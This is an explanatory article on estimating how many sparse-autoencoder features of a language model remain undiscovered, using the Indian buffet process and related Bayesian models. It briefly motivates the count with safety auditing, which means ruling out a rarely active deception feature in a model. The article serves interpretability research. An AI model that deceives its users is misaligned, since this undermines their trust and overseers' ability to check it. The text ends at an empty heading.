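# Estimating how many interpretable features of a neural network remain undiscovered, using the Indian buffet process

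## What is being counted, and why the count is wanted

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal signals of a larger one to break those signals into parts that a person can interpret. Ideally, each part matches one feature. A feature is a property of the input, such as "this text is in French", that the larger network represents internally. Researchers have extracted millions of candidate features from language models in this way, but they cannot say how many they have missed. Geneticists face the same kind of question when they ask how many new variants the next thousand genomes will reveal. One statistical tool for such questions is the Indian buffet process (IBP), a probability model for tables of zeros and ones with no upper limit on the number of columns. To apply it to a neural network, researchers must first decide what a column stands for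 and what it would mean to have found them all.

### Activations and superposition

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. Each layer of the model computes new numbers from the previous ones. These numbers are the model's activations, and a unit that outputs one of them is a neuron. Neurons in language models rarely match features one to one, so counting neurons is not a reliable way to count features. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a single neuron in a small model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

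The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction in the space of activations instead of its own neuron. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, produced the effect in networks small enough to inspect completely. They trained a network to compress five features into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. The network kept only the two most important features when features were present most of the time, but kept more, with overlapping directions, when features were rare.

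When features overlap, a readout of one also picks up a little of the others, which researchers call interference. Interference does less harm when features are rare. Suppose a network uses a single number to store two features, A as a positive value and B as a negative one. A readout that sets negative values to zero (a rectified linear unit, or ReLU) recovers A, and the same readout with the sign flipped recovers B. This fails only when both features are present, which happens once in a million tokens if each occurs independently in one token in a thousand. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) state in their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, that as the two features grow rarer, the share of their variance that the ReLU readout leaves unexplained approaches zero, while any purely linear readout leaves at least half unexplained. They also warn that neurons with several meanings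 do not prove superposition, since rotating perpendicular feature directions produces them too.

A space with thousands of dimensions can hold far more nearly perpendicular directions than it has dimensions, so the size of a network gives no useful upper bound on its number of features. Many of those features are probably very rare. Elhage and colleagues point out that language models hold information about people as little known as several of the paper's authors, whose names presumably appear in fewer than one token in a million.

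### How a sparse autoencoder learns a dictionary

An autoencoder learns to reproduce its own input. The sparse kind takes the activations x at one token and passes them through two steps:

- encoder: z = ReLU(E(x − b) + a)
- decoder: x̂ = Dz + b

Training determines the matrices E and D and the offsets a and b. The vector z has F entries, one per latent, and F is usually much larger than the number of entries in x. Each column of D is a direction in activation space. The F directions together form the dictionary, and F is its width.

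Training reduces the reconstruction error ‖x − x̂‖² while keeping most entries of z at zero. Early versions added a penalty proportional to the sum of the latents' values, but this penalty also shrinks every value towards zero. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) replaced it with the TopK rule, which keeps the k largest latents for each token and sets the rest to zero. This lets the researcher choose the number of active latents directly. The rule is still in use. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026), a study of how multilingual models settle on an output language, uses TopK dictionaries for the Qwen and Llama models. For Gemma, it uses a variant called JumpReLU, which zeroes any latent below a learned threshold.

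This procedure learns each latent as a direction that helps to rebuild activations from few parts, without regard to its meaning. To investigate whether a latent matches a feature, researchers then read the texts on which it fires and change its value to see how the model's output changes.

The dictionaries have grown quickly. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of up to 131,072 latents on a layer of 512 neurons. Eight months later, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, reported training three dictionaries, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents, on Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's mid-sized production model. Fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

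Many latents never fire, so the number of features can't be read off a dictionary's width. Templeton and colleagues called a latent dead if it stayed silent over a sample of 10 million tokens. The dead share was about 2% in the narrowest dictionary, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the widest, which left the widest with roughly 12 million live latents. Gao and colleagues saw up to 90% dead latents when they took no countermeasures. In a dictionary of 16 million latents for GPT-4, they reduced the share to 7% by starting the encoder as a transposed copy of the decoder and adding a training term that uses dead latents to model the remaining error. Because the "dead" label is based on a finite sample, it covers latents that fire rarely as well as those that failed. A latent that fires on one token in 100 million would, if tokens were independent, stay silent through 10 million of them about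 90% of the time.

The unexplained variance doesn't show how many features remain either. A few strong features could account for it, or millions of rare ones, and part of it may not come from features. Gao and colleagues found that they could fit their error curves much better when they included a floor that extra width never removes. They suggest that the floor may come from other kinds of structure in the activations, or from noise.

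### Why anyone wants the list complete

Researchers want to count missing features because they hope a complete list could support claims about safety. Ordinary testing measures a model's behaviour only on the inputs that testers try, while a claim such as "this model will never deliberately deceive its users" also covers inputs that nobody has tried. Elhage and colleagues argued that the ability to "identify and enumerate over all features" would help with such claims, because researchers could check every feature, including ones that represent dangers they had not thought of. They might then show, for instance, that no deception feature takes part in certain circuits, the groups of connected features that carry out a computation. They did not expect a model to lack deception features altogether, since a model of the world has to represent unsavoury behaviour. Olah (2023) returned to the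 idea in *Interpretability Dreams* and called it vague and highly speculative.

A single missing feature can defeat a claim of this kind, and existing dictionaries have known gaps. Claude 3 Sonnet can name every London borough when asked, but Templeton and colleagues could find features for only about 60% of them in the 34-million-feature dictionary.

The count would matter even if the grand aim failed. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, review tests in which sparse autoencoders did worse than simpler methods at detecting known concepts and at steering models towards them. These results led Google DeepMind's interpretability team to give the method a lower priority. They argue that the method's strength is finding concepts nobody had specified beforehand. An auditor who uses a dictionary to look for unexpected biases, for example, still wants to know how much of the search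 remains.

Estimating how many features remain assumes that there is a fixed set to find. Bricken and colleagues declined to say whether features are real components of a model or a convenient description after the fact. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, observed that hoping to list every feature seems to presuppose one objective decomposition. They compared repeated training runs and concluded that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up activation space, not an exhaustive list of features. If they are right, the number of features still missing has meaning only relative to some procedure for finding them. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, defend the opposite view. They prove that if activations are sparse sums of well-behaved feature directions, and the features occur in rich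 enough combinations, then a single set of "atomic" features underlies them. Even on their theory, the total is unknown and probably very large, and the result applies only where its assumptions hold.

### The incidence matrix and three questions about it

Whichever view is correct, the statistics starts from a plain table, the incidence matrix. It has a row for each sample and a column for each feature. A 1 records that the feature is present in that row, however strongly, and a 0 that it is absent. Here the samples are four invented sentences:

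| Row | Ireland | Transport | Time of day | French text | Food |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. "The ferry to Dublin leaves at nine." | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2. "Le train part à neuf heures." | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3. "Dublin's bakers sell soda bread." | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 4. "Trains to Cork run on diesel." | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

N is the number of rows seen so far, and K is the number of distinct features in them. Here N = 4 and K = 5. Features that occur in exactly one row, such as "French text" and "Food", are called singletons. In the older problem of counting animal species, every row would contain a single 1, because an animal belongs to one species. *A Good-Turing estimator for feature allocation models* (Ayed, Battiston and colleagues, 2019) treats features as the generalization of species in which one observation may belong to several categories.

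Now suppose two more sentences arrive, so M, the number of further rows, is 2. "Le boulanger de Cork vend du pain" has the features for Ireland, French text and food. "A judge fined the ferry company" has transport and a feature for courts, which no earlier row contained.

The unseen-feature count is the number of new features that appear in the next M rows. *Scaled process priors for Bayesian nonparametric estimation of the unseen genetic variation* (2021) defines it as a sum over all features, in which a feature adds 1 if it is absent from rows 1 to N and present in at least one of rows N + 1 to N + M, and 0 otherwise.

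The six sentences have shown six features, but the table alone is not enough to determine how many exist in all. The total could be seven or seven million.

The known features cover 80% of the 1s in the two new rows. Those rows contain five 1s, and four of them are in columns that already had a 1 in the first four rows.

The three answers can differ widely. Suppose researchers have found every common feature in a model but none of its million rare ones, each of which appears in a given row with probability one in 100 million. A row then contains 0.01 rare features on average, and the next 1,000 rows will show about ten new ones. If a typical row also holds 100 common features, the known features cover 99.99% of what is present, even though a million are still missing. That coverage is enough for someone who wants to reconstruct activations, but not for someone who wants to rule out a rarely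 active deception feature. The unseen-feature count is the easiest of the three quantities to test, because a forecaster can wait for the next M rows and compare the forecast with the number of new features that appear.

### Three meanings of "undiscovered"

The rows need not be sentences, and the choice of rows changes what it means for a feature to be undiscovered.

With a finished dictionary, the rows can be tokens or whole documents, and the columns are the dictionary's latents. A latent counts as undiscovered until it first fires. Reading more text can reveal more latents, but never more than the dictionary's width F in total, and it cannot reveal a feature for which the autoencoder learned no latent.

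A row can also be a run, meaning one dictionary trained from its own random seed. A column is then a direction that at least one run has found, and undiscovered directions are those that the same training procedure could find but has not found yet. Runs differ enough to make the number of undiscovered directions worth estimating, since two that Paulo and Belrose trained on Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their latents. In this design, K depends on the rule for deciding when latents from separate runs are the same.

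Researchers can instead make the dictionary wider, in which case the undiscovered features are those that a larger F would add. According to the theory of Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, wider dictionaries recover more of the features, starting with the most common, so width would measure search effort. But doubling the width changes the procedure rather than adding another draw from the same one. The IBP treats rows as exchangeable, meaning that the probability of a set of rows doesn't depend on their order, whereas a series of ever wider dictionaries has a built-in order.

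A figure from one design cannot replace a figure from another. A million more documents might activate no new latents in a dictionary, while another training run might find thousands of directions that the first run missed.

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have fitted an IBP to a language model's dictionary to count the features still missing. The two closest papers each do part of this. *Concept Modeling with Superwords* (2012) uses an IBP with documents as rows and concepts as columns, but it draws the concepts from the text, not from a network's activations. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) uses an estimator from the unseen-species problem to estimate how many different meanings a language model's answers to a question could take. Each answer has one meaning, as each animal has one species, and the method does not involve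 the model's internal features.

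## The Indian buffet process and its rule for new features

The Indian buffet process is the limit of the beta-Bernoulli model, a simpler model whose incidence matrix has a fixed number of columns, J. Each column has its own probability θ, the feature's prevalence, and each entry in the column is 1 with probability θ, independently of the others. Griffiths and Ghahramani (2005), in *Infinite Latent Feature Models and the Indian Buffet Process*, drew the prevalences from a beta distribution, a distribution on the numbers between 0 and 1, and then let J grow without limit.

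### Removing the limit on columns

Griffiths and Ghahramani gave the beta distribution the density (α/J)θ^(α/J − 1), where α (alpha) is the mass, the first of the process's three parameters. The average prevalence is then α/(J + α), so a row contains Jα/(J + α) features on average. With α = 10, that average is 9.1 when J is 100 and 9.99 when J is 10,000. As columns are added, the average prevalence falls and the average number of features per row approaches α.

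Now suppose n − 1 rows are known and row n is about to arrive. If a feature appeared in m of the earlier rows, the model gives it a probability of (m + α/J)/(n + α/J) in the new one. As J grows, two things happen:

- For a feature already seen, the term α/J vanishes and the probability becomes m/n.
- For a feature not yet seen, m is 0 and the probability shrinks towards zero. But there are J − K such features, and the average number that appear for the first time in row n approaches α/n.

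When many independent events are each very unlikely, the number that occur follows a Poisson distribution. If its mean is μ, the probability of exactly k events is e^(−μ)μ^k/k!. The number of new features in row n is therefore Poisson with mean α/n.

### The buffet

Griffiths and Ghahramani named the process after the lunch buffets at London's Indian restaurants, which seemed to offer endless dishes. Customers represent rows, and dishes represent features.

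1. The first customer takes a Poisson number of dishes, with mean α.
2. Customer n takes each dish that earlier customers have tried with probability m/n, where m is the number of customers who took it.
3. Customer n then takes a Poisson number of new dishes, with mean α/n.

In one run with α = 10, the first customer took 17 dishes. The second took 7 of those and 3 new ones. The third took 3 dishes that both had tried, 5 that only the first had tried, and 2 new ones. The three customers tried 22 different dishes in total, a little above the average of 10 + 5 + 3.3 = 18.3.

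We can also apply the rule to the four invented sentences about ferries, trains and bakers. Their matrix has ten 1s, or 2.5 per row, so we take α = 2.5. The Ireland feature appeared in three of the four sentences, so the fifth has it with probability 3/5. "French text" appeared once, so its probability is 1/5. The fifth sentence should bring 2.5/5 = 0.5 new features on average, and the sixth 2.5/6 ≈ 0.42.

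K, the number of distinct features after N rows, is the sum of the new features in each row. It follows a Poisson distribution with mean α(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N).

### Why the order of customers does not matter

Each customer, representing one row of the matrix, takes α dishes on average, regardless of their position in the queue. Customer n takes an average of (n − 1)α/n old dishes and α/n new ones, where a new dish is one that no earlier customer took. Position affects only this split, so the share of new dishes falls from all of them for the first customer to almost none for the thousandth.

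Following individual dishes makes the point exactly. Take three customers and count the dishes that exactly two of them try:

- Customers 1 and 2 only: the first takes α dishes on average, the second takes each with probability 1/2, and the third refuses each with probability 1/3. The result is α/6.
- Customers 1 and 3 only: the second refuses with probability 1/2 and the third accepts with probability 1/3, which again gives α/6.
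- Customers 2 and 3 only: the second takes α/2 new dishes and the third accepts each with probability 1/3, so the answer is α/6 once more.

The same cancellation works for any number of rows. The denominators are 1, 2, …, N whatever the order. In the numerators, the acceptances after the first contribute 1, 2, …, m − 1 and the refusals contribute 1, 2, …, N − m. The average number of features with any particular pattern of m ones in N rows is therefore α(m − 1)!(N − m)!/N!, which depends on m alone.

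This holds only if the columns have no set order. A table that lists dishes in order of first appearance reveals who came first, so Griffiths and Ghahramani treat tables that differ only in column order as the same table.

Forecasting also requires that the model's description of the first N rows stay the same when more rows arrive. Broderick, Jordan and Pitman (2013) call this property consistency in *Cluster and Feature Modeling from Combinatorial Stochastic Processes*. The buffet process has it because no customer's choices depend on later customers.

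### The beta process behind the buffet

By de Finetti's theorem, rows that are exchangeable however many there are behave as if they were drawn in two stages. The first stage fixes hidden probabilities, and the second uses them to draw each row independently. Thibaux and Jordan (2007), in *Hierarchical Beta Processes and the Indian Buffet Process*, identified the first stage for the buffet as the beta process. A draw from the beta process is an infinite list of prevalences, one per feature. Each row then includes each feature independently, with probability equal to that feature's prevalence.

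The prevalences form a Poisson process, a set of random points between 0 and 1. The number of points in any interval has a Poisson distribution, and the counts in non-overlapping intervals are independent. A rate measure gives the expected number of points in each interval. For the buffet above, this measure can be derived from the finite model. Each of the J columns has a prevalence with density (α/J)θ^(α/J − 1), so the densities add up to αθ^(α/J − 1), which approaches α/θ as J grows.

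With α = 50, this rate implies about 115 features (50 × ln 10) with prevalence between 0.1 and 1, another 115 between 0.01 and 0.1, and 115 more for every further tenfold drop. The model therefore contains infinitely many features, but a row has only 50 on average because the rare ones seldom appear.

### Three parameters

With α alone, a researcher cannot change the number of features per row without also changing the number of distinct features in the table. Ghahramani, Griffiths and Sollich (2006) separated the two in *Bayesian nonparametric latent feature models* by adding a second parameter, the concentration c. Customer n takes a dish already chosen by m customers with probability m/(c + n − 1), and a Poisson number of new dishes with mean αc/(c + n − 1). Setting c = 1 restores the original rule. When c is close to zero, everyone copies the first customer, and when it is very large,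 customers hardly share dishes. By the paper's formula, 100 rows with α = 10 contain on average about 20 distinct features if c is 0.2, 52 if c is 1 and 157 if c is 5, although the number of 1s in the table averages 1,000 in all three cases.

In 2009 Teh and Görür, in *Indian Buffet Processes with Power-law Behavior*, added the discount, σ (sigma), which is at least 0 and less than 1. It makes dishes that few customers have tried less likely to be chosen again. The parameters must satisfy α > 0 and c > −σ, and the rule for customer n becomes:

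- Take each old dish with probability (m − σ)/(c + n − 1).
- Take a Poisson number of new dishes with mean α(c + σ)_(n−1)/(c + 1)_(n−1).

The rising factorial (a)_b is the product of b factors a(a + 1)(a + 2)…(a + b − 1), with (a)_0 = 1. For the fourth customer, with c = 1 and σ = 0.5, the ratio is (1.5)_3/(2)_3 = (1.5 × 2.5 × 3.5)/(2 × 3 × 4) ≈ 0.547. If α is 50, the fourth customer takes about 27 new dishes on average, compared with 12.5 when σ is 0.

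The discount σ subtracts the same amount from every dish's count, so it matters most for rare dishes. With σ = 0.5, it halves the count of a dish that one customer has tried but reduces the count of a dish that 100 have tried by only 0.5%. New dishes make up the difference, so each customer still takes α dishes on average.

The matching rate measure is

ν(dθ) = α × Γ(1 + c)/[Γ(1 − σ)Γ(c + σ)] × θ^(−1−σ) × (1 − θ)^(c+σ−1) dθ.

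The gamma function Γ extends the factorial to numbers between the integers, and the fraction containing it keeps the average number of features per row at α. The factor θ^(−1−σ) determines how quickly the number of features grows as they become rarer. The table gives the average number of features in each band of prevalence, calculated from this formula for α = 50 and c = 1.

| Prevalence | σ = 0 | σ = 0.5 |
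|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 or more | 115 | 111 |
| 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 115 | 428 |
| 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 115 | 1,374 |
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 115 | 4,352 |

The two columns are nearly the same for common features, and both settings average 50 features per row. The columns differ for rare features, the ones researchers are likely to have missed.

### Forecasting the unseen-feature count

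Given the three parameters, the forecast is a sum over the customers still to come. Masoero, Camerlenghi and colleagues (2019), in *More for less*, a paper on predicting the discovery of genetic variants, proved that after N rows the number of new features in the next M is Poisson, with mean

α × Σ (c + σ)_(N+m−1)/(c + 1)_(N+m−1), summed over m = 1, …, M.

An integral gives the same number and shows which features contribute to it. A feature with prevalence θ stays out of N rows with probability (1 − θ)^N and turns up at least once in the next M with probability 1 − (1 − θ)^M. The mean is the product of these two, weighted by the rate:

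∫ (1 − θ)^N × [1 − (1 − θ)^M] ν(dθ).

Common features add almost nothing to the forecast because they have already appeared in the first N rows. Extremely rare features each add little because they probably won't appear in the next M rows either. Most of the forecast comes from features with a prevalence of around 1/N or less.

Take α = 50, c = 1 and N = M = 1,000. With σ = 0, the ratio in the sum simplifies to 1/(N + m), so the mean is

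50 × (1/1,001 + 1/1,002 + … + 1/2,000) = 34.6.

With σ = 0.5, the same sum gives 1,478 expected new features in the second thousand rows, compared with about 35 when σ = 0.

A Poisson count has a standard deviation equal to the square root of its mean, so 95% of outcomes should fall between about 23 and 46 in the first case and between about 1,400 and 1,550 in the second. These ranges are narrow because α, c and σ are assumed to be known. Masoero and colleagues note that, once these parameters are fixed, the forecast depends on the observed rows only through their number, N. A researcher who had seen 300 features in N rows would make the same forecast as one who had seen 3,000. The observed features can affect the forecast only if they are used to choose the parameters.

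The two settings also differ in how many distinct features the first 1,000 rows contain, which is about 374 on average when σ is 0 and about 3,470 when σ is 0.5. A researcher who had found 3,470 features would reject the first setting, but could still keep σ at 0 by raising c to about 16.8. The model would then also give 3,470 features and 50 per row, but it would forecast only about 575 new features instead of 1,478. The number of features found so far and the average row size therefore do not determine the forecast. The number of singletons would help distinguish the two models, since the table should contain about 1,780 of them if σ is 0.5 and about 830 if σ is 0 and c is 16.8.

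### Logarithmic and power-law growth

The gap between the forecasts widens with more data. With σ = 0, the number of distinct features grows roughly as αc ln N, so each doubling of the rows adds roughly the same number of features. In the example with c = 1, going from 1,000 to 2,000 rows adds 35 features, and so does going from 2,000 to 4,000.

With σ above 0, growth follows a power law. Broderick, Jordan and Pitman (2011), in *Beta processes, stick-breaking, and power laws*, worked out the exact constant, where Teh and Görür had given only the order of growth. For large N, the number of distinct features approaches

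(α/σ) × Γ(1 + c)/Γ(c + σ) × N^σ.

With σ = 0.5, the number of features seen after N rows is about 113 × √N. Going from 2,000 rows to 4,000 adds about 2,090 features, more than the previous doubling did. After a million rows, the total is about 720 features with σ = 0 and about 112,700 with σ = 0.5.

Under a power law, new features still become rarer per row, because N^σ grows more slowly than N. But they never run out under either kind of growth, because the model has infinitely many features by construction. Getting an infinite total after fitting the model to a table is therefore not evidence that a network has infinitely many features.

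Text gives some reason to expect power laws. Teh and Görür fitted both versions to messages from 20 online newsgroups, with documents as rows and the words they contain as features. The fitted σ averaged 0.47, and c averaged 4.1. When they forced σ to be 0, c rose to 25.9 to account for the many words that appear in only a few documents, and the model fitted the word counts much worse. Including σ made little difference when they used the models to sort messages into newsgroups, a task that did not involve counting new words. Accuracy was 79.9% with σ and 78.7% without it when training data were scarce, and 85.5% for both when they were plentiful. A network's features need not follow the same law as words.

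The discount does not change how much the number of features varies between rows, because each row's count remains Poisson with mean α. If α is 50, about 95% of rows should have between 36 and 64 features. Broderick and colleagues proved that the number of features per row cannot follow a power law in any model where features are independent and their prevalences have a finite sum. The model would therefore fit badly to a collection that mixes one-line messages with whole books.

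The independence assumption is a simplification. Masoero and colleagues use it for genetic variants, even though nearby variants often occur together, because it makes the calculations much easier and their forecasts did well with it.

### Counting only the interpretable features

The model so far includes every feature, whether or not a person could make sense of it. A researcher can restrict it to interpretable features using thinning, a standard property of Poisson processes. If each point in a Poisson process survives with some probability, independently of the others, the surviving points form another Poisson process, whose rate is the original rate times that probability.

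If every feature has the same chance q of being interpretable, whatever its prevalence, then the number of new interpretable features is Poisson with mean

q × α × Σ (c + σ)_(N+m−1)/(c + 1)_(N+m−1), summed over m = 1, …, M.

With q = 0.7, the forecast of 34.6 falls to 24 and the forecast of 1,478 to about 1,035.

If the chance depends on prevalence, it becomes a function q(θ) and has to go inside the integral:

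∫ q(θ) × (1 − θ)^N × [1 − (1 − θ)^M] ν(dθ).

The difference can be large, because the features still to be found are rarer than those already known. In an invented example with σ = 0.5, 80% of features with a prevalence above 1 in 1,000 are interpretable, but only 20% of those below are. After 1,000 rows, about half of the 3,470 known features lie on each side of that threshold, so a researcher who checked them all would find about 50% interpretable. Applying that share to the forecast gives about 739 new interpretable features. But about 91% of the new features lie below the threshold, and the integral gives only about 378. If rare features were easier to interpret than common ones, the constant share would underestimate the number instead. Repeated training runs offer some evidence about which formula to use.

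Thinning assumes that interpretability is a fixed property of each feature and is independent across features. If interpretable features came in groups, the mean would still be right, but the actual count would vary more than a Poisson count with the same mean.

Thinning features is also different from missing some of their appearances. Masoero and colleagues model a sequencing machine that detects a variant with probability φ (phi) each time it is present. A variant missed in one genome can still be detected in the next, whereas a feature that nobody can interpret never enters the count. In the formula, φ multiplies θ within the two brackets and leaves the rate unchanged. If the detector catches half of all appearances in both old and new rows, the forecast of 34.6 hardly changes, because features missed in the old rows and first detected in the new ones make up for those still missed. The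 forecast of 1,478 falls to about 1,045. If instead half the features are uninterpretable, both forecasts halve.

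## Letting the data inform the prediction, and whether the total is finite

Once α, c and σ are fixed, the IBP's forecast depends on the observed rows only through their number, N. *Scaled process priors for Bayesian nonparametric estimation of the unseen genetic variation* calls this "a questionable oversimplification" and attributes it to the Poisson process. Splitting the points of a Poisson process into seen and unseen features gives two independent Poisson processes, so the number of seen features gives no information about the number still unseen. Researchers can address this by fitting the parameters to the data or by choosing a different prior that links the seen features to the unseen ones.

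### Fitting the parameters to the rows already seen

Choosing a prior's parameters from the data instead of in advance is called empirical Bayes. Masoero and colleagues do it by making the model forecast rows that they already have:

1. Treat the first two-thirds of the rows as a small pilot study. With N = 1,000, that is 666 rows.
2. Go through the other 334 rows and record, after each one, how many features have appeared that were absent from the first 666.
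3. For a trial choice of α, c and σ, calculate the forecast for the same 334 points.
4. Square the differences, add them up, and search for the parameters that make the sum smallest.
5. Put those parameters into the forecasting formula, now with all N rows as the past.

They also tried several splits instead of one and saw no noticeable difference.

The more common method is to maximize the marginal likelihood, which means choosing the parameters that give the observed table the highest probability. Masoero and colleagues avoided it because the formula contains many gamma functions, which made the search numerically unstable. The marginal likelihood also has no simple form when the sequencing machine misses variants.

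The marginal likelihood depends on how many rows each feature appears in, so singletons affect it. The least-squares method uses only the curve of new features in the last third of the rows, and very different parameters can produce almost the same curve. Suppose the true values are α = 50, c = 1 and σ = 0.5. The last 334 rows are then expected to add about 656 new features. Setting α to 3.95, c to 816 and σ to 0 also gives 656, and the two expected curves always differ by less than one feature over those rows. The forecasts are still close for the next 1,000 rows, at 1,478 and 1,416 new features, but for the next 999,000 rows they are about 109,300 and 20,400.

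A researcher could reject the wrong setting by checking that it implies 4 features per row instead of 50, and about 2,580 distinct features in the first 1,000 rows instead of 3,470. But the least-squares method doesn't include these checks. The method is safer for forecasting the total in twice as much data than in a thousand times as much.

### Treating the mass as unknown

Ghilotti, Camerlenghi and Rigon (2024), in *Bayesian analysis of product feature allocation models*, change the prior by giving α a gamma distribution, which is a distribution on the positive numbers. With shape a and rate b, its mean is a/b and its variance is a/b². The result is a gamma mixture of IBPs.

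To state the forecast, write g(N) for the sum of (c + σ)_(i−1)/(c + 1)_(i−1) over i = 1, …, N. An IBP with known α shows αg(N) distinct features on average in N rows. After a researcher has found K features, the distribution of α is again gamma, with shape a + K and rate b + g(N). A larger K therefore raises the estimate of α, and with it the forecast. The unseen-feature count follows a negative binomial distribution, which is what a Poisson count becomes when its mean is uncertain and follows a gamma distribution. Its mean and variance are:

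- mean: μ = (a + K)/(b + g(N)) × [g(N + M) − g(N)]
- variance: μ + μ²/(a + K)

This example again uses c = 1, σ = 0.5 and N = M = 1,000. The prior for α has mean 50 and standard deviation 10 (a = 25, b = 0.5). The table compares the forecasts for three possible values of K, with approximate 95% intervals in brackets.

| Features found, K | IBP with α fixed at 50 | Gamma mixture of IBPs |
|---|---|---|
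| 3,000 | 1,478 (1,402–1,553) | 1,279 (1,195–1,363) |
| 3,470 | 1,478 (1,402–1,553) | 1,478 (1,388–1,568) |
| 4,000 | 1,478 (1,402–1,553) | 1,702 (1,605–1,798) |

At K = 3,470, where the means agree, the gamma mixture's interval is about a fifth wider than the IBP's, and the difference grows with the horizon. For the next 999,000 rows, the IBP's interval extends only 0.6% either side of its mean, compared with 3.4% for the gamma mixture. The IBP's relative width shrinks to zero as the horizon grows, and it is hard to believe that an extrapolation becomes proportionally more certain the further ahead it reaches. The gamma mixture's relative width levels off.

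If the researcher estimates α from the same rows, the mean may not change. For given c and σ, the marginal likelihood is highest at α = K/g(N). Ghilotti and colleagues centre the gamma prior on that estimate, so the updated mean of α equals the prior mean, and the prior variance affects only the width of the forecast interval. They illustrate this with 102 plots in a Danish forest, where surveyors had recorded 215 plant species. The forecast for 1,000 more plots is 204 new species regardless of the prior variance of α. The 95% interval is 176 to 232 when that variance is 0.01, which is practically the Poisson interval, and 166 to 244 when it is 100.

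Even the wider interval is computed as if c and σ were known. Setting σ = 0 and c = 16.8 gives the same 3,470 features but predicts about 575 new ones, far below the gamma mixture's range of 1,388 to 1,568. To include this uncertainty, a researcher has to put priors on c and σ as well. Ghilotti and colleagues did this for their forest data and got results similar to those from the fitted values.

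### Scaled processes

*Scaled process priors for Bayesian nonparametric estimation of the unseen genetic variation* introduced the stable-beta scaled process, which also gives a negative binomial forecast but through a different construction. It starts with an infinite list of positive sizes, drawn from a Poisson process with rate σs^(−1−σ). Dividing every size by the largest one, and leaving the largest out, gives numbers between 0 and 1 that can serve as prevalences. Because the largest size is random and affects every prevalence, the features already found carry information about it, and so about the features still missing. The last step gives the largest size a distribution that keeps the formulas simple.

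Ghilotti and colleagues later showed that this model is a gamma mixture of IBPs in which c must equal 1 − σ. The restriction has little effect on the mean forecast in the running example. With σ = 0.5, K = 3,470 and a vague prior, the scaled process forecasts about 1,463 new features, compared with 1,478 when c is 1. But it implies about 63 features per row instead of 50, because it has no separate parameter for how widely rows share features. Teh and Görür fitted σ = 0.47 and c = 4.1 to newsgroup messages, whereas the restriction would require c = 0.53.

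In tests on cancer genomes, the scaled process gave better calibrated intervals than the IBP, though they were still imperfect. Its forecast depends on both N and K, but not on the number of singletons once the parameters are fixed. Two tables with the same N and K would get the same forecast even if one had twice as many singletons, unless the researcher fitted σ to each table separately.

### Two families of models

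All these models give infinitely many features. To see what the alternatives are, it helps to look at the probability that a model assigns to a whole table. For many exchangeable models, this depends only on the number of rows in which each feature appears, m₁, …, m_K. *Feature allocations, probability functions, and paintboxes* (2013) named it the exchangeable feature probability function. It has a product form if it can be written as

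V_(N,K) × W_(m₁)U_(N−m₁) × … × W_(m_K)U_(N−m_K).

The factor V depends only on the numbers of rows and features. Each feature contributes a factor W for the ones in its column and a factor U for the zeros. In the original buffet process, W is (m − 1)! and U is (N − m)!, the same factorials that appear in the formula for the average number of features with a given pattern.

Battiston, Favaro and colleagues (2016), in *A characterization of product-form exchangeable feature probability functions*, asked which models of this form are consistent, as the buffet process is. They proved that W must be (1 − σ)_(m−1) and U must be (c + σ)_(N−m), with σ < 1 and c > −σ. The sign of σ then determines the rest:

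- If σ is at least 0, the model is an IBP or a mixture of IBPs with different values of α. The total number of features is unlimited.
- If σ is negative, the model is a beta-Bernoulli model or a mixture of such models with different numbers of columns, J. The total is finite.

In the beta-Bernoulli model, each of the J prevalences comes from a beta distribution with parameters −σ and c + σ, which has mean −σ/c. A feature seen in m of the first N rows has probability (m − σ)/(c + N) of appearing in the next one, the same formula as in the IBP. A negative σ adds to the feature's count. For given c and σ, all models in the same family give a known feature the same probability of reappearing and differ only in their predictions of new features.

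The theorem covers only models with a product form. A researcher who wants the probabilities of different features to interact needs a model outside both families.

### Estimating a finite total

When J is finite, researchers can treat it as unknown and estimate it. Let r be the probability that a feature stays out of all N rows, which is (c + σ)_N/(c)_N. If J were known, J − K features would be missing, and the number that appear in the next M rows would be binomial. Ghilotti and colleagues worked out what happens under two priors for J:

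- If J has a Poisson prior with mean λ, the number of missing features is Poisson with mean λr.
- If J has a negative binomial prior with mean μ₀ and variance μ₀ + μ₀²/n₀, the number of missing features is negative binomial with mean (n₀ + K)r/(n₀/μ₀ + 1 − r). Its variance is again the mean plus the squared mean divided by a number, here n₀ + K.

Adding K gives the total. The Poisson prior has the IBP's weakness, because K does not appear in the formula for the missing features.

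Suppose σ = −1 and c = 1,001, so the average prevalence is about 1 in 1,000 and half of all features stay unseen after 1,000 rows. A researcher who expects 10,000 features in total should find about 5,000 of them. A Poisson prior gives 5,000 missing features whether the researcher finds 4,000 or 6,000. A negative binomial prior with the same mean and n₀ = 1 gives about 4,000 missing features in the first case and 6,000 in the second. The Poisson prior is a poor choice when researchers are unsure of the total beforehand, as they are with neural networks.

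The two priors can agree closely when their centres are well chosen. Ghilotti and colleagues fitted both to tree species in 50 one-hectare plots on Barro Colorado Island in Panama, where surveyors had found 225 species, and took the centre of each prior from the data. Both gave a total of about 296 species, with 95% intervals of 280 to 313 for the Poisson prior and 278 to 316 for the negative binomial. The model implied that about 71 species were missing, but the forecast for 1,000 more plots was only 42 new species, because the rest were so rare that even a survey of that size would probably not find them.

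### How many are left in all

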